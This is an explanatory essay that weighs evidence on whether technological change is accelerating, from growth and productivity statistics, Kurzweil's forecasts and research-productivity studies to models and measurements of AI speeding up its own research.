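Income per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. At that rate, Americans become about 29 times richer over 200 years, but this is exponential growth with no upward trend in the rate. The United States is a useful test because it has long been near the technological frontier. Countries such as Japan grew faster for a time, but they were catching up by adopting methods that others had developed.

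Economists do not have a simple explanation for this steadiness. In Jones's equation, steady growth in the number of people would produce steady growth in technology. But Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, without a matching slowdown in the growth of income per head. A growing share of people working in research may have made up the difference, though that share cannot rise for ever. Roodman concludes that two centuries of steady growth might be a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or a stage on the way to slower growth. He takes his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that output could rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or could collapse if production destroyed resources it depends on.

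His argument is a fair reason not to treat 1.7 per cent as fixed, but a weaker reason to expect a new acceleration soon, because the cause Kremer identified for the old one no longer operates. The long record supports the accelerating-change argument's premise that growth rates have risen, if one measures from foragers to the twentieth century. World population grew about 27 times as fast in the 1960s as it had on average between 4000 BC and AD 1500. The record doesn't support the further claim that growth rates are still rising, and the population figures contradict that claim.

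Past accelerations don't provide a date for the next one, because the estimate depends on how one measures the time between them. Roodman counts at least two great accelerations in 10,000 years. If they arrive at random in calendar time, the chance of another in any given century is about 2 per cent. But it might be better to measure the interval in doublings of population or output. Population doubled about seven times between 5000 BC and 1750, and world output has doubled roughly seven times since then. By that measure, the next acceleration is due about now. Two earlier cases are too few to show which measure is right.

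## Has each recent decade brought more change than the last?

Records since 1900 are good enough to compare single decades, which tests more directly whether change is still speeding up. The table uses three measures for the United States. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use its growth to estimate technological progress. Life expectancy at birth reflects improvements in medicine, sanitation and food. Computing power per dollar is the measure Kurzweil relies on most.

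| Decade | Total factor productivity, growth per year | Life expectancy, years gained | Computing per dollar, doublings per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | under 1% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1910s | under 1% | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 1920s | 1.9% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 1930s | 1.9% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1940s | 1.9% | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 1950s | 1.9% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 1960s | 1.9% | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| 1970s | 0.6% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 1980s | 0.6% | 1.7 | 6.9 |
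| 1990s | 0.9% | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| 2000s | 1.3% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2010s | 0.6% | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 2020s | 0.9% | 0.2 | 5.8 |

The productivity figures up to the 1980s come from the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). They are averages for 1890–1920, 1920–70 and 1970–94, so the same figure repeats across decades. The later ones come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs in the private nonfarm business*, and the last three cover 2000–07, 2007–19 and 2019–24. The two series use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The life expectancy figures come from the National Center for Health Statistics, and the last two rows cover 2010–19 and 2019–24. The computing column uses Kurzweil's fitted curve until 2000 and then measurements of graphics chips by the research institute Epoch AI.

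None of the three measures has kept accelerating to the present. Productivity grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century. In *Long-run TFP Growth*, Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020) found two waves of growth in the rich economies since 1890, the first from electrification and the second from information technology, followed by a persistent slowdown. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States* implies growth of 1.2 per cent a year from 1954 to 1960 and 0.6 per cent from 1960 to 2021, although the earlier figure is inflated because 1954 was a recession year.

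Steady percentage growth would still add more output each decade than the last. But productivity may not grow by a steady percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two models across countries and periods, one in which productivity grows by a constant percentage and one in which it grows by a constant amount. The constant-amount model fit the data better, which would mean that each decade brings the same amount of progress as the last.

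Gains in life expectancy slowed more clearly. Americans gained about 21 years between 1900 and 1950, under 9 in the next half-century, and about 2 between 2000 and 2024. This is partly because saving a baby adds perhaps 75 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds about nine, and most of the fall in infant deaths had happened by 1950. The United States has also done worse than other rich countries recently. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time, and found that it rose at a steady rate of almost three months a year for 160 years.

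Kurzweil (2002) said in *Where will technology lead us?* that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. But US life expectancy had risen by about seven weeks a year during the 1990s, and it rose by about 0.2 years in total from 2012 to 2024.

### Is computing still doubling every year?

Computing is Kurzweil's strongest example. His fitted curve implies nearly 9 doublings of computing power per dollar in the 2000s, 10 in the 2010s and 11 in the 2020s, or about one a year.

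The measured pace is much slower. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. It later divided the combined performance of AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). That interval excludes Kurzweil's one-year doubling and narrowly excludes the sixteen months he gave in 2024.

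The result is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Each dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, compared with about 500 times if the amount had doubled every year.

Recent growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then close to a doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Looking only at 2025 would seem to support Kurzweil. The measure also depends on prices, and Nvidia charges a large margin. Google's TPU v6e chip offers over three times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200, but Epoch AI values the Google chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at their selling price. Peak performance on a specification sheet may also differ a good deal from performance in use.

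Computing has kept improving exponentially, far faster than any other major industry. But its doubling time is no longer shrinking as Kurzweil's 2001 curve required.

### Gordon's special century

Gordon argues that American daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than in any period before or since. In 1870 most families had no running water, lit their homes with candles or oil lamps, and travelled locally on foot or by horse. He cites a North Carolina housewife of the 1880s who fetched water eight to ten times a day. Over a year, she walked 148 miles to do this and carried more than 36 tons of water. By 1970 almost every American home had piped water, a flush toilet, electric light, a refrigerator and a telephone, and most households had a car.

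Gordon argues that many of these changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in less than a century, and airliners today fly no faster than the 707 did in 1958. Once every house has a tap, the gain from installing one can't be repeated. Inventions since 1970 have been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information, which he considers a narrower part of life than food, clothing, housing, transport, health and work.

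In an earlier paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), Gordon asked readers to choose between two options. The first was to keep everything invented up to 2002, including a laptop and running water, and give up everything invented since. The second was to have all the newer inventions, including smartphones and Facebook, but give up running water and indoor toilets. He expected nearly everyone to choose the first.

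Most people would also keep the plumbing, but comparing it with ten years of gadgets is an unfair test of pace, because plumbing took several generations to reach most homes. Comparing single decades is fairer to the present. The share of American homes with electricity rose from about 35 per cent to 68 per cent during the 1920s. According to surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 81 per cent in 2019. The smartphone spread faster, although it could rely on electricity and mobile networks that already existed. Gordon's claim is about how much an invention changes life once people have it, and few inventions have changed it more than electricity in the home.

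Economic historians also dispute how far a few great inventions drove the special century. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, made new productivity estimates for 1899 to 1941. According to an earlier version, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, growth was lower than economists had thought, varied greatly over time and came from many sources of innovation. The study rejected the idea that one dominant technology such as electricity had raised productivity everywhere. This weakens Gordon's list of inventions as an explanation but doesn't affect his account of daily life.

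### Do the statistics miss recent progress?

Many economists and technologists reply that productivity figures miss what the internet provides. A search engine is free to its users, so it adds to measured output mainly through advertising. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up search engines for a year (*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, 2019). The median answer was $17,530, far more than any search company earns per user.

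But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has grown worse, and older statistics missed a great deal too. In 1924, President Calvin Coolidge's sixteen-year-old son died of an infected blister. A few dollars' worth of antibiotics could later have cured such an infection, but national output includes only the money spent on the drugs, not the value of the life saved.

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew much more slowly after 2004 than in the decade before. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson calculated that output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher if the earlier pace had continued. To test whether the slowdown was real, he looked for signs that this missing output had been produced but not measured.

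- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.
- The largest published estimate of the uncounted benefits of the internet came to less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.
- If digital industries had produced even a modest share of it, their true growth would have been several times their measured growth.
- If firms were paying workers to make products they then gave away, national income should exceed measured spending. It did, but the gap had opened before the slowdown, and it came from high profits and not from wages.

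Together, Syverson's tests make it very unlikely that free digital goods explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. He did not compare measurement errors in the 1950s with those in the 2010s, so his tests provide less direct evidence about Gordon's longer comparison.

A different reply is that the benefits are late. The economic historian Paul David argued this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied about 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged buildings around the flow of work.

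Syverson accepts a version of this argument. With Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training, software and reorganisation. The statistics count this spending as a cost but omit the know-how it creates, so productivity looks too low at first and too high later. Their correction for computers and software raised the estimated level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

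Recent figures give this some support. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) puts trend growth in American labour productivity at 2.5 per cent a year, up from less than 2 per cent between 2009 and 2019. But later data are weaker. Quartz (2026) reported annualised growth of 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put total factor productivity growth in private business at 0.8 per cent for 2025. Even a trend of 2.5 per cent would be below the 2.7 per cent that labour productivity growth averaged from 2000 to 2007.

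Advocates of the accelerating-change argument can attribute flat or falling productivity growth to delayed benefits only if the delays have become longer. If technology had been accelerating all along and its benefits always arrived thirty years late, productivity would accelerate too, thirty years later. The personal computers of the 1980s and the web of the 1990s are now old enough for their effects to show.

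### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked at what it takes to keep technology improving. They began with a simple identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. Because a laboratory also uses equipment, they counted "effective" researchers by dividing total research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

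Steady progress can require increasing effort. The doublings described by Moore's law came about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end of that period each one required more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity had therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

They found the same pattern in most places they looked. For corn, the range depends on whether one counts only research on breeding better seed or also research on things like pesticides.

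| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 7 to 11 years |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 years |

Across the whole economy, the number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth roughly halved, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity for cotton, however, rose slightly on the broader count of research. For corn and soybeans, the economist Matt Clancy notes in a review of this evidence, research effort rose at least sixfold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in another review that the slowdown in American farming extends beyond yields, and that climate and pests cannot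 easily explain it. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues also compared years of life saved with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, and found that the same research effort saved fewer and fewer years.

These results allow a rough estimate of the strength of feedback. Suppose research productivity falls by β per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in technology. Then, with S researchers and technology at level A,

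growth rate of A = k × S / A^β, so dA/dt = k × S × A^(1 − β).

Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. With a fixed number of researchers, the level of technology, A, then increases at a speed proportional to A^0.8 for chips and A^−2.1 for the economy. The exponent for chips is fairly close to the 1 that exponential growth requires. In the economy as a whole, each advance has made the next so much harder that the same number of researchers would make ever smaller gains.

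This is direct evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that a given amount of research effort keeps adding to knowledge at the same proportional rate. Growth has continued because people kept adding researchers, and whether it can speed up depends on whether technology can supply research effort as well as ideas. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that outsiders often misread the study as a forecast of decline, though societies can get better at looking for ideas even as ideas get harder to find.

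The measure itself is also open to question, because it treats percentage growth as the output of research. A researcher who adds the same amount to a larger total therefore counts as less productive. In line with Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold over forty years. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each was adding more than 50,000 times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the start. Anyone who cares about absolute capability could call that a huge rise in productivity. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity has perhaps tripled since the 1930s, so a 41-fold fall in research productivity in percentage terms is still more than a tenfold fall in absolute terms.

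### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

The number of researchers is a poor measure of the kind of discoveries they make. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how disruptive discoveries are in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive discovery makes people stop citing the work it was built on. For example, after Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, biologists cited them and had little reason to cite the earlier, mistaken models.

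Their CD index is the average score of later works that cite a paper, its references or both. A later work scores 1 if it cites only the paper, −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

The average disruption index, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90 per cent for papers in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and by 79 to 92 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed roughly constant, neither accelerating nor declining. The averages fell because the amount of less disruptive work grew, much as Huebner's rate of innovation per head could fall while the total was still rising.

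In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and his colleagues questioned the data. They noticed that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because no later paper can be recorded as citing those references. Such papers are more common in older records, often because the database failed to capture their reference lists, so old science looks more disruptive than it was. When the group removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared.

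Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a meaningful decline remains even when they use their critics' own dataset and exclusions. But *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) describes a separate problem. Modern papers have longer reference lists, so a later author is more likely to cite both a paper and something it cites, which lowers the index even if science has not changed. The reported fall of more than 90 per cent is therefore probably much too large, and the true decline is still disputed. The figures from Bloom and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they measure results such as crop yields and do not depend on citation habits.

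### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has also tested his view of change by publishing dated predictions. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years.

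Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers rate Kurzweil's predictions so that he would not have to rely on one judge, especially Kurzweil himself. For Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A second group of volunteers rated them separately and more harshly. For the 2019 predictions, he used 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings in all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

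| Forecasts for | Judge | True or mostly true | Partial or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as true because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore iPods on their blouses. He also claimed success for displays that project images directly onto the eye, because military units used them and a few companies sold them. He pointed out that he had not said they would be common. Yet in his 2002 talk he had said that by 2009 "going to a web site" would mean entering a virtual reality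 environment through such displays. That prediction described an everyday activity, and it had not come true.

The volunteers may have erred the other way, since some probably didn't know about new products already on sale. The count also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. One prediction was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong scored this as one miss and one hit, although the hit took no foresight. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* likewise found the forecasts hard to score.

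Nobody else made a comparable list of predictions in 1999, so it is impossible to say how well an ordinary expert would have done against Kurzweil. Armstrong thought that getting even 30 per cent right was far better than chance for such specific predictions, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions were impressive. In the 1980s, for example, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

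The misses matter more for accelerating change, because in so many of them Kurzweil expected things too soon. The 34 volunteers unanimously rated five of the 2019 predictions false, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could pass for a real person in the room. His software predictions did better, though they often came true late. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment observed in 2020 that speech recognition and everyday machine translation had become good enough only in the previous few years.

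His accuracy also fell from the ten-year forecasts to the twenty-year ones, which is normal because errors accumulate with time. But if he had been right about the acceleration and wrong only about which products would appear, the second decade should have brought many advances larger than he predicted. The volunteers' results mostly show predicted changes that had not yet happened.

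## Could AI make technological change speed up?

For most of history, growing populations supplied more inventors, and better technology fed more people. That loop broke when richer parents chose to have fewer children. AI could supply the missing inventors. A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as it has chips for. If the copies then find ways to make the model more efficient, the same chips can run more of them.

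### More researchers against harder ideas

Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = d × L^m × A^(1 − b).

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The constant d on the right sets how productive each researcher is. The other two constants describe what holds research back.

- m, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If m is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
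- b, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = d × L^m / A^b.

If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as technology improves. People can keep it steady only by adding researchers, and Bloom and colleagues found that people had been doing this.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning the research it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power that runs it. Research labour is then L = C × A, and the equations become

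dA/dt = d × C^m × A^(1 + m − b)

growth rate of A = d × C^m × A^(m − b).

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^m. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^b. With computing power fixed, growth is faster than exponential if m is greater than b, exponential if they are equal, and slower if m is smaller. The table shows one case where m is greater than b and one where it is smaller. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

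| Doubling of efficiency | m = 0.8, b = 0.5 | m = 0.5, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 0.81 years | 1.23 years |
| 3rd | 0.66 years | 1.52 years |
| 4th | 0.54 years | 1.87 years |
| 10th | 0.15 years | 6.5 years |
| All ten | 4.7 years | 30 years |

With m = 0.8 and b = 0.5, efficiency reaches infinity after 5.3 years, unless a minimum cycle time or a ceiling on efficiency stops it first. With m = 0.5 and b = 0.8, AI still does all the research, but progress slows down.

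Buying more chips can prevent that slowdown. If m is less than b and computing power grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows m/(b − m) times as fast as computing power, or 1.67 times as fast for m = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that pace, efficiency would double about every four months for as long as chip supply could sustain the growth in computing power. AI can therefore cause a large and lasting jump in the rate of progress even if it can't make the rate keep rising.

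Nobody has measured m and b well for AI software. Assuming m is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate b at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. On those estimates, the loop could easily sustain itself in chip design but not in the economy as a whole. In a realistic version of the argument, therefore, AI research speeds up first, and AI then supplies cheap research labour to the rest of the economy.

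The equation also leaves out intelligence. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally intelligent AI researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade. To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People don't think any faster, so it is as if everyone were awake for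 only an hour and forty minutes a day. Such a decade might well count as a technological singularity.

Their argument compares how fast human and AI research effort are growing. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together these would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, a growth rate of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate.

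This hardly matters until AI reaches parity, because before then AI does only a small share of research. Parity is when AI systems together can do about as much of the thinking in research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it within two decades, and perhaps much sooner, and they estimate growth over the decade that follows.

| Growth over the decade after parity | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
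|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power used to run models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |
| Number of human researchers | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

The aggressive case, unlike the conservative one, includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of a loop strong enough to accelerate progress.

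They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold. A tenfold increase would not be enough, because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers would have grown greatly over an ordinary century. If human research effort would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year, the idea-production equation gives a similar figure of about 850-fold with m = 1. With m = 0.5, which means much of the extra effort is duplicated, the figure is about 25,000-fold.

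Both figures are far below ten million. In the conservative case, the equation gives about 320 years of progress in the decade if m = 1, and about 220 if m = 0.5. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on whether AI labour can replace human researchers and whether research labour is what limits progress, and much less on the exact growth rates or m.

The falling cost of using AI is weak evidence that AI could make technological change speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of matching GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on a wide-ranging exam called MMLU fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in less than three years. This shows that developers can quickly make an existing ability much cheaper, but they may not be able to do the same for the ability to choose a good research question, which is much harder to test.

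### Thorstad's case for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a more ambitious thesis, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks claims of such rapid growth need much stronger evidence. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through a thousandfold increase or more.

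His opponents have tended to argue from examples. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat cleverer than the average person but could design a computer. Thorstad answers that this shows, at most, that the claim holds at one level of intelligence, while a singularity needs it to hold at every level along the way. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was but did not design the first computer.

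Thorstad also points out, citing Bloom and colleagues among others, that good ideas become harder to find. A reader of Harris's summary replied that standard growth models already include these diminishing returns and still predict explosive growth if AI can do most economically useful work. Someone defending the paper answered that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as a reason to ask for strong evidence, not as decisive. In terms of the equation, a positive b doesn't rule out acceleration, but Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence that m is larger.

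Better hardware may also add less and less intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. According to research Thorstad cites, exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another, as Ord points out for chess. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. A weaker version of Thorstad's point still holds, because without an agreed scale for intelligence, his opponents can't say what a thousandfold increase would be either.

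The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) made a different objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, before AI could do much research. He argued that getting better at a task is not the same as getting better at improving. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people had designed every improvement to deep learning itself. Events have since weakened this argument. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how people once wrote all the company's code and AI agents now write and edit entire files. But Walsh's arithmetic still holds. If the first improvement adds 50 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, AI could improve itself for ever without doubling its intelligence.

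Harris's readers also disagreed about what counts as acceleration. Economic growth that jumped from 2 to 20 per cent a year and stayed there would be accelerated, but not accelerating. Thorstad's defender insisted on this distinction because the singularity hypothesis predicts a rate that keeps rising. The distinction matters less for the broader claim that people would lose track of events. That might happen even at a steady 20 per cent a year, since the economy would double in under four years.

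### Work that AI cannot hurry

A research project involves more than thinking. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose thinking takes up 80 per cent of the time and experiments the other 20. Making the thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast. Making it a thousand times as fast only raises this to 5. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work.

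MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow progress, and they assume AI research effort would need to grow 10,000-fold instead of about 1,000-fold to compensate. But if the experiments can't go any faster, no amount of extra thinking can make up for the delay. They argue more convincingly that the research itself could be done differently. AI systems could reuse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most informative experiments. People could also run more experiments in parallel.

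They add that overall progress is an average, so it could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stood still. How much that average matters depends on what people want from progress. A century's progress in mathematics in a decade would be remarkable, but it would not help a patient waiting for a drug that still needs years of trials.

Other constraints apply to AI research itself.

- **Computing power.** AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach power and other limits. At the 4.5-fold annual growth they report, that takes about six years.
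- **Data.** Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training on problems with answers that a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power.
- **Capital.** Faster chips require new factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories and more robots, but they concede that people would have to build the first ones, so this would start gradually.

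One of Harris's readers objected to treating these as separate obstacles. A laboratory that runs short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. This is a good reason to doubt that any single shortage will stop AI research, but the argument is less convincing when several inputs run short at once or the delay comes from outside the laboratory.

New inventions also take time to spread. Factories, for example, took decades to adopt electric motors. AI advisers might shorten such delays, but managers, regulators and customers would still have to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves argue that human decisions and institutional schedules are hard to speed up.

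### What the newest measurements show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It times people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time people take. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months after METR's update of November 2026 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). He reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

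The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's earlier tasks took people no more than 16 hours, so if a model completed nearly all of them, METR could not tell how far its horizon extended beyond the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, but the times for these tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The change of tasks also means that the fall from 7 to 3.6 months may not reflect acceleration alone.

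Even a perfectly measured horizon would cover only one kind of work. Ord points out that the horizon, like the average time between failures, could become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

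Data from inside the companies suggest a similar gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own use of AI. Real research tasks are messier than METR's test tasks, and the ones AI can complete are much shorter. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but a research feedback loop depends on this sort of work.

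Spending on AI at OpenAI rose much faster. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that the researchers, or at least their employer, consider AI worth paying for, but not how much more the researchers discover by using it.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from a study of one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as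 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this acceleration by expanding its computing power faster than before. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

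Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, and its estimates were lower than METR's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its September documentation for one model, and 1.7 for a later model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

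This also helps explain why another measure shows no recent acceleration. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, began rising faster in 2024 and has since risen at a steady rate. METR used Anthropic's version of the index and added the unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone looking only at public models could argue the pace has not changed, apart from one jump with a model called Mythos. The apparent acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

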